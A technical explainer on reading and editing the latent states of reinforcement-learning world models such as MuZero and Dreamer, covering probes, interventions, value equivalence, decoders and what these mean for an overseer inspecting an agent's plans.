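# Reading and editing the latent states of MuZero, Dreamer and similar world models

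## What are MuZero and Dreamer, and how are their latent states examined?

MuZero and Dreamer are reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Both also learn a model of their environment. MuZero runs its model forward before each move to compare possible continuations, while Dreamer uses its model to practice during training. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which was developed at DeepMind. MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, without the built-in rules that AlphaZero had. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and collected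 diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

In both agents, the model works on latent states. These are vectors of numbers in which a neural network summarises the agent's situation, and they are not designed for humans to read.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over a trajectory, which is a sequence of real interactions with the environment. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy. In chess the only reward comes at the end (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), so the value of a position is the expected result.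 In longer tasks a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. MuZero on Atari games and DreamerV3 both use 0.997 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% as much as an immediate one.

A world model is a learned network that predicts how the latent state changes after an action. An agent can use it to produce rollouts, which are imagined sequences that require no interaction with the real environment.

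### MuZero: three functions and a search

MuZero consists of three functions. The representation function h computes a first latent state, s⁰, from recent observations. In Go, its input is the last eight board positions. On Atari, it is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, because an action in a video game may have no visible effect. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs the next latent state and the reward for that step. It replaces the perfect simulator that AlphaZero used. The prediction function f takes any latent state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is the network's estimate, before any search, of how good each action is, expressed as probabilities. Applying g repeatedly gives s¹, s², s³ and so on, which represent a line of play simulated entirely inside the model.

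Training adjusts all three functions together. The procedure draws a stretch of recorded play, encodes its starting point with h, and then unrolls g for five steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At the start and at each unrolled step it compares the model's outputs with targets from the record:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

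The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and on Atari it is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them. The policy target is the share of visits the tree search gave to each action at that point in the game, so the network learns to imitate the result of a many-step search in a single step.

None of these terms compares a latent state with a screen or a board, or with the latent state that h would compute from the next observation. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dynamics function learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. As a result, the internal state has, in the words of Schrittwieser and colleagues, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". They hoped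 for value equivalence, which means that the model gives the right values whether or not its states resemble real ones.

When MuZero has to act, it builds a tree with s⁰ at the root. Each branch is an action, and each node is a latent state that g computed. The search runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 on Atari. A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, and at every node it takes the action with the highest score. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write the score in a compact form:

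Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + visits to a)

Q(s,a) is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking action a in state s. MuZero rescales it to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far in the tree, because raw scores vary greatly between games. P(s,a) is the policy prior. The fraction shrinks as the search revisits the same action and grows slowly as it visits the alternatives, so the search eventually returns to actions it has rarely tried. The factor c sets the weight of this exploration bonus relative to Q. It starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, reaching only about 1.29 after 800.

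Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One move has a prior of 0.6 and 80 of those visits, so its bonus is about 0.09. Another has a prior of 0.1 and 4 visits, so its bonus is about 0.25. The search will choose the second move over the first unless the second's Q is lower by more than about 0.16. It would hardly ever try a move with a prior near zero, however good the move was.

When the walk reaches an action not yet tried from that node, g computes one new latent state, f evaluates it, and the result updates the averages back along the path. After the last simulation, MuZero samples an action with probabilities based on the visit counts at the root, often sharpened to favour the most visited actions.

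MuZero's search uses the rules of the game only at the root, where the program masks illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, only the learned prior keeps out illegal moves, and a simulated line can continue past the end of the game, so a node need not correspond to any position that could occur.

### Dreamer: memory, sample and imagination

DreamerV3 splits its latent state into two parts. Versions 1 to 3 of Dreamer share this design, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The first part, hₜ, is a persistent memory that a recurrent network updates at every time step t. The second, zₜ, is a set of discrete codes which the model samples afresh each time. Three equations tie them together:

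hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The memory depends on the previous memory, the previous sample and the previous action aₜ₋₁. The second line is the posterior, the distribution from which the model samples zₜ once it has the observation xₜ. The third is the prior, which predicts the sample from memory alone. The model uses the prior during imagination, when it receives no observations.

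Three output networks, or heads, take hₜ and zₜ as input. One reconstructs the observation, such as the screen image, another predicts the reward, and the third predicts whether the episode continues. Errors in all three shape the latent state. Two further loss terms pull the prior and posterior towards each other using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The stronger term trains the prior to predict the posterior. The other, at a tenth of the weight, makes the posterior easier to predict. Both terms switch off once the divergence falls below a small threshold, which guards against states that are perfectly predictable because they contain no information.

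Dreamer's behaviour comes from two more networks, an actor that outputs a probability for each action and a critic that estimates value. Both learn from imagined trajectories, each starting from a latent state computed from a recorded observation. At each step, the actor chooses an action, and the world model advances hₜ, samples ẑₜ from the prior and predicts the reward. This repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps, and the critic's estimate is used in place of later rewards. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated.

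MuZero searches when it acts, but standard Dreamer does not. DreamerV3 updates hₜ and zₜ from the new observation and samples an action from the actor "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues write. Dreamer stops imagining futures once training is over, but its encoder and memory network must keep running because the actor takes hₜ and zₜ as input. The claim by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, that agents of this type no longer need the world model after training is therefore too strong for Dreamer. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, built a variant of DreamerV3 that imagines short futures before each action and uses them to refine its estimate of the present state.

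Four other systems matter as points of comparison.

- TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, has no decoder, learns by predicting its own next latent state along with reward and value, and plans at every step over sampled action sequences.
- IRIS, by Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, turns each screen into a few discrete tokens, predicts the next tokens with a transformer (the architecture behind language models), and learns its policy in imagination without search.
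- DIAMOND, one of two world models that Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined, generates the next screen with a diffusion network, the technique behind many image generators.
- LeWorldModel learns from neither reward nor reconstruction, only by predicting the next latent state under a constraint that keeps the states varied, and plans by searching for actions that lead to the latent state of a goal image.

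### Encoded and unrolled states

A latent state is either encoded or unrolled. An encoded state comes from a real observation. In MuZero it is s⁰, and in Dreamer it is hₜ together with a zₜ from the posterior. An unrolled state comes from the world model applying actions to an earlier latent state, without any new observation. He et al. distinguish the two with one index for the real time step of the encoding and another for the number of imagined steps since. If the agent actually took the same actions, a state encoded at move 5 and unrolled for two steps should describe the same situation as the state encoded at move 7, but whether it does has to be tested.

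In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) turn this comparison into a score called latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of an episode, unroll the model along the recorded actions, and measure how well the unrolled states match the states encoded from what actually happened, with 100% meaning a perfect match.

A single move by MuZero in Go can depend on up to 800 unrolled states, so a reading method that works only on encoded states would miss nearly all of the search. In Dreamer, the action depends directly on the encoded state, and the unrolled states are used earlier, to train the actor.

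### Reading a latent state with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a known variable, such as the position of the ball, from latent states. The researcher freezes the agent's network so that training the probe doesn't change it, then collects latent states together with the true value of the variable. The researcher trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. For Atari games, the true values come from the console's memory. Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game this way.

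The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. On test data, the score can fall below 0 when a probe has fitted noise in its training data and does worse than guessing the average.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so when it succeeds, the variable lies along a single direction in latent space. A nonlinear probe, usually a network with two hidden layers, can also find variables that are encoded nonlinearly. Its success is weaker evidence that the agent represents the variable, because the probe may compute it from information that the agent's own network never combines. Zhang therefore reports results for both and uses the gap between them to measure how nonlinear the encoding is.

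A high probe score means little without controls. One control shuffles the labels, so that each latent state is paired with the ball position from some other frame. Any score the probe still gets does not come from the latent state. A second control trains the same probe on raw pixels to check whether the variable is already easy to read from the input. In Zhang's Breakout data, a linear probe on raw pixels recovers the paddle's position almost perfectly, so an equally good score on the latent states is no evidence that the world model computed it. The third control replaces the trained network with an untrained one that has random weights, since even random layers preserve some information about their input.

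The split between training and test data also matters, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and a probe trained on one frame can score well on its neighbour by memorization. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by holding out whole episodes, and they report the probe's error as a percentage of a shuffled control's error.

A decoder is similar to a probe, but it predicts a whole screen or board instead of one variable. The original MuZero has no decoder. Dreamer has one because reconstruction is part of its training. Maes and colleagues trained one for LeWorldModel only to inspect its states, and did not use it to train the model itself.

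### Testing use with an intervention

A probe shows that information is present. It cannot show that the agent's later computations depend on it, since a network may carry along a variable that nothing downstream reads. To test for use, researchers change the latent state and watch what follows. In Zhang's protocol the change is a shift along the probe's own direction:

new state = old state + α · w

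Here w is the weight vector of the linear probe, scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the shift. Zhang applied these shifts inside the transformer of IRIS and measured how much its predictions of the next tokens changed, using KL divergence and the share of tokens that changed. If larger shifts produce larger changes, Zhang infers that the model uses that direction.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output, and KL divergence measures only the size of the change. A more convincing experiment would compare the result with equally hard pushes along random directions and check that the output changed in the expected way. For example, moving the encoded ball to the left should make the predicted ball appear further left. Zhang concedes that pushing along one direction is a coarse method.

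Where a researcher can intervene depends on the architecture. In MuZero, a researcher could alter s⁰ before the search, or a single node within the tree, and see whether the value, the visit counts or the chosen move change. In Dreamer, the natural targets are hₜ and zₜ, and the outcome to measure is the actor's action probabilities. Benfeghoul and colleagues already change hₜ directly while the agent runs, though they do this to improve its play rather than to explain it.

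### Why an overseer would ask

An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for what an agent does, can at least read what a language model writes while it reasons, though that text may be unreliable. With MuZero, an overseer can read the search tree without a probe to see which sequences of actions it explored, along with their visit counts and predicted rewards and values. But the latent states stored in the tree's nodes can't be read this way, so an overseer can see that the search rated a line of play highly and favoured it, but not what situation the model predicted at the end. Replaying the moves on a real board, which is possible in Go but has no equivalent in most practical settings, would only show where they actually lead, and an overseer worried about a faulty plan needs to know what the model predicted.

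When Dreamer chooses an action, it makes no plan that an overseer could inspect. An overseer can run the world model forward from the current state and decode the predicted states into images, but the agent did not use that rollout to choose its action.

The latent states are the obvious place to look for what these records leave out. How useful they are depends on what the vectors encode and how accurate the predictions built on them are. If the vectors encode enough and the predictions are accurate enough, an overseer might use them to notice a bad plan in time, or even to change it.

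## What does training require a latent state to contain?

Training requires a latent state to contain only the information that helps reduce the loss. If two situations are the same in everything the loss measures, the network may give them the same vector, and they then can't be told apart from that vector. Different training signals let the network discard different information. MuZero learns from reward, value and policy targets, Dreamer learns mainly from images, and a growing group of models learns by predicting its own next latent state.

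### Value equivalence

The formal definition of value equivalence, the property that Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped MuZero's model would have, starts from the Bellman update, the basic calculation of value-based planning. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π picks in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. A learned model predicts its own rewards and next states, so it has its own version of the update, T̃_π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the environment if, for a chosen set Π of policies and a chosen set V of functions,

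T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

How much the model may leave out depends on the set of policies and the set of functions, V. With one policy and one function, many wrong models pass. Each new function rules some out, unless it is a weighted sum of functions already in V. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, four policies (one for each action) and 100 linearly independent functions rule out every model that doesn't have the true transition probabilities.

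A planner has no use for arbitrary functions, however. It needs the values of policies. In a sequel, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, apply the update over and over. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true value v_π from any starting function, so V drops out and the condition becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value of π according to the model. Many different models can meet this condition even when Π contains every possible policy. Any model that meets it for all deterministic policies still yields an optimal policy in the real environment.

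The remaining freedom can produce models that allow impossible moves. On a small grid world of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues sampled a properly value-equivalent model and found many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids. Every policy still had the same value in the model as in the grid. An overseer who read predicted positions out of such a model would see impossible routes with correct values.

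The same paper connects the condition to MuZero through an inequality:

(error in proper value equivalence for π)² ≤ C · (average MuZero loss)

Here π is the agent's current policy and C is a constant. The error is the gap between the policy's true values and the values that come from unrolling the model K steps and adding the true value at the end. To derive this result, Grimm and colleagues assume that value errors are smooth, replace MuZero's cross-entropy loss on Atari with a squared loss, treat the search's value estimates as equal to the network's, and omit the policy term. They acknowledge that this abstracts away many details.

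Even taken at face value, the inequality covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. To narrow this gap, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies and trained MuZero's model on their values too, which produced a small but significant improvement in the median Atari score. In tests of MuZero, He and colleagues found that its values were unreliable for policies unlike those it had trained on.

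The omitted policy term, however, requires a latent state to also hold whatever the search's choice of move depends on. In their first paper, Grimm and colleagues count these policy outputs among the functions that MuZero's model has to get right, and suggest that the variety of its policies and functions may explain MuZero's strong performance.

### A lamp that never affects reward

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving a room, and the door is ten steps away. A lamp on the wall is on in some episodes and off in others, but it affects neither the reward nor how the agent moves.

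In both rooms, the starting position has a value of about 0.97 with a discount factor of 0.997, the immediate reward is 0, and the best move is towards the door. If MuZero's representation function maps the two rooms to the same vector, none of the three errors in its loss increases. No probe, linear or otherwise, can then recover whether the lamp is on, because its input is the same in both cases. At best, it can output the overall probability that the lamp is on.

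The lamp example also shows how value equivalence differs from proper value equivalence. Suppose V includes a function that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The Bellman update of that function contains the probability that the lamp will be on at the next step, so a value-equivalent model has to predict the lamp. Proper value equivalence doesn't require this. Grimm and colleagues prove that if part of the state has no effect on the value of any policy in Π, a model may give that part any dynamics, so the lamp could flicker or vanish in the model without harming the plan.

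A variable can matter because the agent uses it as a cue, even if the environment attaches no reward to it. If Π includes a policy that walks to the door when the lamp is on and waits when it is off, that policy has different values in the two rooms, so the model must distinguish them.

MuZero doesn't have to discard the lamp either, because a network that gives the two rooms different vectors can achieve the same loss. The theory establishes only what a model may leave out. It also takes the environment's states as given, whereas MuZero learns its encoding and its model together. The step from "may ignore the lamp" to "may give both rooms the same latent state" is therefore an inference from MuZero's loss.

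The difficult cases for an overseer are those in which the latent state may omit something that matters to people. For example, if the designers left a machine's warning light out of the reward, MuZero's training would give it no reason to represent the light.

### Reconstructing the image

Dreamer's decoder has to reconstruct the screen from the latent state, so its loss penalises leaving out a lamp, but only slightly. A 64×64 image has 4,096 pixels, and a lamp of 4 pixels takes up about 0.1% of them. Suppose those pixels switch between black and white, the lamp is on half the time, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. If the latent state doesn't record whether the lamp is on, the decoder does best by drawing it grey, which gives an error of 0.5 per pixel and a total squared error of 1. Getting every other pixel wrong by 1.6% of the brightness range would add the same amount to the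 loss. Early in training, when the walls and floor are still blurry, sharpening them reduces the loss far more than encoding the lamp would.

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in reconstruction in general, large irrelevant areas such as the background dominate the learning signal. The ball in the Atari game Pong is a real counterpart to the lamp, and some world models learn it only weakly.

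Still, Dreamer's latent state is shaped mostly by images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, blocked different learning signals from reaching the latent state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, and less on predicting reward and value. This is nearly the reverse of MuZero, and is a reason to expect Dreamer's states to hold more of the visible scene than MuZero's.

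Training requires less of unrolled states than of encoded ones. Dreamer's decoder trains on encoded states, while unrolled states depend on the prior, and the KL terms that train the prior switch off below 1 nat. If the prior predicts everything else perfectly but gives even odds on whether a lamp is on, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the loss would not correct it. Training can therefore require Dreamer's encoded states to contain whether a visible lamp is on without requiring the same of its unrolled states. This is a calculation from the published loss, not a measurement, and in a busier scene other errors would push the total above the threshold, so the loss would penalize the lamp error again.

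### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

A model trained only to predict its own next latent state can make perfect predictions by encoding every observation as the same vector, which contains no information about the observation. Researchers call this collapse, and every method of this kind needs a safeguard against it, such as LeWorldModel's constraint that keeps the states varied.

Such a constraint requires variety but doesn't specify which variables should provide it. The state can omit the lamp, because a state without it predicts the next state without it perfectly well. It can also include the lamp, since a lamp that is on for a whole episode is easy to predict and provides some of the required variety. If the lamp flickers at random, encoding it adds an error that no amount of training removes, so self-prediction favours leaving it out, while reconstruction favours keeping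 it.

Three variants of Dreamer from March 2026 remove image reconstruction and train on learned features of the image instead. All three keep the RSSM, the reward and continuation heads and the KL terms, so their latent states still have to represent whatever predicts reward.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) turns each screen into a vector of continuous numbers and trains the memory hₜ to predict the vector for the screen at time t before the model sees that screen. It was tested on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 14.5%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10), and DreamerV3 collected more total reward. With neither reconstruction nor the new prediction loss, the score fell to 3.2%. Training on only reward, continuation and the KL terms did not put enough into the latent state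 for the agent to learn much from it.

R2-Dreamer compares the latent state with features of the current screen. Its loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α · Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch of data, between the i-th number in a linear projection of the latent state and the j-th number in the image encoder's output. The first sum makes the latent state carry each feature of the encoder's output. The second stops the features from duplicating one another, which prevents collapse, and α sets its weight. Each feature counts equally, however few pixels it covers, though nothing guarantees that the encoder devotes a feature to the lamp.

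Morihira and colleagues tested small objects by shrinking the important parts of five control tasks, for example reducing a target to a third of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer substantially outperformed DreamerV3 and the other baselines. These objects affect reward, so training DreamerV3 to predict reward should have encouraged its latent state to preserve them, but apparently that was not enough. The evidence is indirect because they compared scores and the image regions that influenced the policy, and did not probe the latent states for the objects' positions.

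*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) describes NE-Dreamer, which uses the same kind of loss but with the next screen as the target. A small transformer takes the past latent states and actions and predicts the encoder's output for the next screen. On four first-person tasks that test memory and navigation, NE-Dreamer outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer at equal model size. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when Bredis and colleagues trained the model to match the current screen instead.

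They also trained a decoder on the frozen latent states of all three agents. The images decoded from NE-Dreamer's states kept the relevant objects in place over time. In those from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, an object could appear at one step and fade at the next, even though the scene had not changed. The comparison rests on example images without a score, but it suggests that training a model to reconstruct the screen, as DreamerV3 was trained, does not guarantee a complete latent state.

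### What an overseer loses with the decoder

Standard Dreamer trains a decoder to reconstruct images from its latent states, so an overseer can use it to view an imagined future without building a separate tool. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five images and a sequence of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames. Variants trained without reconstruction have no such decoder, but they can train faster, which gives developers a reason to prefer them. In Morihira and colleagues' test on a single graphics card, R2-Dreamer, one of these variants, trained in 4.4 hours, while their own version of DreamerV3 took 7.0.

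An overseer can replace the tool by fitting a decoder to frozen latent states, as Bredis and colleagues did and as Hauri and Zenke did for their illustrations. This requires recorded screens paired with latent states, and the overseer has to refit the decoder whenever the agent is trained further. The original decoder also shaped what the latent state contained during training, which a decoder fitted later cannot do. If the lamp is missing from the latent state, the later decoder can draw only a typical or average lamp, and the picture may still look plausible.

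Some evidence suggests that this pressure preserves information useful beyond the original task. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore without task reward, using 24 exploration objectives, and then trained policies for new tasks inside the resulting world models. Models with reconstruction generally did better than versions without it, which were built on NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, especially when learning from images. There were exceptions, including one family of exploration objectives that worked better without reconstruction in Craftax, a version of Crafter. The three versions also differed in more than their main loss. An overseer's question is like a new task in that it may concern something training never rewarded.

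### Does competence force a model to be complete?

Two sets of theorems appear to conflict with this. They state that an agent good at enough different goals must encode how its environment works, whatever loss it was trained on.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent. From its policy alone, they construct an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

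√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. The method gives the agent goals that can be met by achieving either of two incompatible sub-goals. The agent's choice shows which sub-goal is more likely to succeed, so a series of these choices narrows down the probability.

The proof requires a finite environment that the agent observes in full, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of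 their environment.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from values instead of choices. Let Q(s, a, g) be the value of action a in state s when the agent pursues goal g. Then

Q(s, a, g) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g) ]

where V(s′, g) is the value of the next state s′ under that goal. If the values and rewards are known, each goal supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states. In a finite environment with random transitions, as many goals as states are generally enough to solve for them. If each action has a single certain outcome, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because the solver only has to find the next state whose reward and value match.

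"Almost every" here means that the exceptions would have probability zero if someone drew the rewards at random from a continuous range. Designers don't choose rewards that way, so exceptions can occur in practice. The lamp is one, because the two rooms have exactly the same reward and value and the matching step cannot choose between them. Letcher and colleagues give another, a maze in which all squares equally far from the goal have the same value. They also prove that extra policies and discount factors cannot generally make up for having only one reward function.

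Their experiments make a stronger case than the theorems for expecting rich models in practice. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm on just four goals, each a target position for its fingertip, and extracted a model from its values. Although the values had large errors, the model was accurate enough to plan for kinds of goals the agent had never trained on, such as reaching a given joint velocity. None of the rewards depended on velocity, so a variable can be absent from the reward and still be recoverable. But velocity determines where the arm goes next, and so affects the value of every position goal, whereas the lamp doesn't affect any of the agent's goals. Their conjecture is limited to variables that depend on one another in this way.

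A single-task MuZero or Dreamer agent does not meet the assumptions of either paper. MuZero playing chess has one goal, and it cannot return to an earlier position after a capture, which breaks the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. Its reward is the same for every win, so it is far from a random draw. Dreamer usually sees only part of its environment, a case that Letcher and colleagues exclude, and it learns the values of states rather than of actions. DreamerV3 is not a general agent in the sense of Richens and colleagues, because each of its 150 tasks has a separately trained agent. Even its long Minecraft task follows one fixed sequence of items.

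If an agent were instead trained on many goals, including switching off the lamp, the two rooms would have different values under that goal. An agent that computed its values from the latent state would then need a different latent state for each room. The theorems would still not show where in the network the information is stored, or that a simple probe could find it.

For single-task agents, the contents of the latent state depend heavily on the game. Almost any stone on a Go board can affect who wins, so training MuZero to predict the result already favors encoding most of the position. Much of an Atari screen is scenery that doesn't affect the score, so training MuZero to predict the score does little to favor encoding it.

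## Can board positions and game screens be recovered from MuZero's latent states?

MuZero's training encourages encoding a Go board more strongly than an Atari screen, so boards should be easier to recover from its latent states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) began with a problem so small that the latent states can be plotted directly.

### Encoded and unrolled states drift apart

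In the control problem MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. Two numbers, position and velocity, fully describe the car's situation. De Vries and colleagues trained MuZero agents on this problem with latent states of only four or eight numbers. They plotted the states in three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

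Before training, the network encoded all situations at nearly the same point. By the end, the encoded states formed a bent and stretched copy of the grid of positions and velocities, although neither was part of the loss. The bending reflected the dynamics. Some situations have similar positions and velocities but are many steps apart because the car must first swing the other way, and the network placed these far from each other.

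De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run twice, once by encoding every real observation with h, and once by encoding only the first observation and repeatedly applying g with the recorded actions. The two paths should coincide, but the unrolled path ran through a completely different region, as it did in repeated experiments. MuZero's loss doesn't prevent this, because the prediction function f can give the right outputs for both kinds of state even if the encoded and unrolled versions of one situation are different vectors. A probe trained only on encoded states may therefore fail on unrolled states that contain the same information in another form.

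To bring the paths together, they tried adding one of two penalties to the loss. Write sₜᵏ for the state encoded at time t and unrolled k steps, oₜ for the observation at time t, and d for a decoder:

contrastive penalty = Σ ‖ h(oₜ₊ₖ) − sₜᵏ ‖²

decoder penalty = Σ ‖ oₜ₊ₖ − d(sₜᵏ) ‖²

The contrastive penalty pulls each unrolled state towards the encoded state for the same moment. Its gradient does not pass through these target encodings, so the dynamics function must learn to match them. Both penalties brought the unrolled and encoded paths closer together, and the contrastive penalty had the larger effect. Both also sped up learning in MountainCar, where reward is rare, though every version reached the same optimal performance. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with frequent reward, neither penalty gave a consistent benefit.

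In a further test, the agents saw real observations only at fixed intervals and relied on unrolled states in between. All versions kept solving MountainCar with gaps of up to 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One version, with the contrastive penalty and four-number states, did so with gaps of up to 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. Each result comes from a single run. Still, standard MuZero's unrolled states apparently held what the agent needed for about ten steps, even though they lay in the wrong region.

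### Training MuZero with a decoder

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used a decoder on larger games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained one agent per game with the loss

L = L_MuZero + λ_d · L_d + λ_c · L_c

L_MuZero is the usual loss on rewards, values and policies. L_d is the difference between the real observations and the decoder's output, summed over the encoded state and five unrolled states. L_c is a consistency loss with the same purpose as the contrastive penalty. Guei and colleagues took its form from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero that learns an Atari game from two hours of play.

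For board games, the weight λ_d was 1 and λ_c was 0, so there was no consistency loss. For Atari, λ_d was 25 and λ_c was 1. The decoder had to reproduce the last eight positions and whose turn it was in Go, but only the current screen in Atari, although the encoder received eight screens.

| Game | Strength with decoder | Strength without | Decoded from encoded states | What degrades when unrolled |
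|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go 9×9 | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo | stones accurate | stones blur by 20 steps |
| Gomoku | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo | mostly accurate, a few false blurry stones | stones blur by 20 steps |
| Breakout | 359 points | 383 points | bricks and paddle, but no ball | score, paddle, bricks |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 points | 3,733 points | maze, but moving objects unclear | score, Pac-Man, ghosts |
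| Pong | 19.7 points | 20.1 points | blurry ball | score, ball |

Guei and colleagues calculated the Elo figures from 200 games against the agent without a decoder, whose rating they fixed at 1,000. A lead of 89 points corresponds to scoring 125 out of 200, and a lead of 49 points to scoring 114. These gains may be due more to chance variation between training runs than to the decoder. When they trained Go agents with eight combinations of λ_d and λ_c, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

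The safer conclusion is that adding a decoder weakens play only slightly. Similarly, Hamrick and colleagues had found that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero hardly changed final performance on a small Pac-Man game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three control tasks, though agents usually began improving sooner. On Atari, however, Guei and colleagues' comparison agents kept the consistency loss, so they were not standard MuZero agents either.

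These agents had networks of two or three repeating units called residual blocks, compared with 16 in the original MuZero, and trained with 16 or 18 simulations per move instead of 800 or 50. Guei and colleagues set out to explain why MuZero is superhuman despite an inaccurate model, but at least one of the agents they examined was not superhuman. The Ms. Pacman agent scored 4,529 points, below the human score of about 6,950 that Ye and colleagues list and the median of about 45,000 for Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero.

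### What the pictures show

The table's descriptions of encoded states cover familiar situations from the last rounds of self-play. Guei and colleagues also decoded situations from the first rounds, when the agents had barely learned to play. For these, the decoder drew blurry stones where none stood, and it blurred or dropped bricks in Breakout, ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. The encoder and the decoder had both trained mostly on competent play, so we can't tell from the pictures which of them failed. The pictures would be least reliable in unusual situations, where an overseer would need them most.

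The decoder fails to draw the ball in Breakout, perhaps because the ball covers so few pixels, but the ball's position is almost certainly in the latent state in some form. MuZero's policy and value depend on that state alone, and an agent could hardly average 359 points without tracking the ball. An object's absence from a decoded picture is thus weak evidence that it is absent from the latent state. A probe for the ball's coordinates would be a better test, but Guei and colleagues did not train one.

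Observations decoded from unrolled states were compared with the real ones after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Decoded boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. Decoded Atari screens contained more mistakes, especially in small moving objects.

They also used PCA to plot whole games as paths, this time from the decoded observations instead of the latent states. In Go and Gomoku, the path stayed close to the real one even when the model had unrolled every state from the opening position, although the decoded boards contained several mistakes. In the Atari games, the path stayed close only when it was decoded from states unrolled for five steps.

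Training also unrolls the model for five steps. The dynamics function receives the encoded state and states unrolled up to four times, and the loss includes nothing after its fifth output. At a sixth step, its input is a state unrolled five times, which it never received in training, so training never corrected its errors there. Board games may tolerate this better because a move changes the board in the same simple way however far ahead it is, but this is a guess.

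Search relies on these later steps. Guei and colleagues report an average tree depth of about 15 for 400 simulations in Go and Gomoku, three times the depth that training covers.

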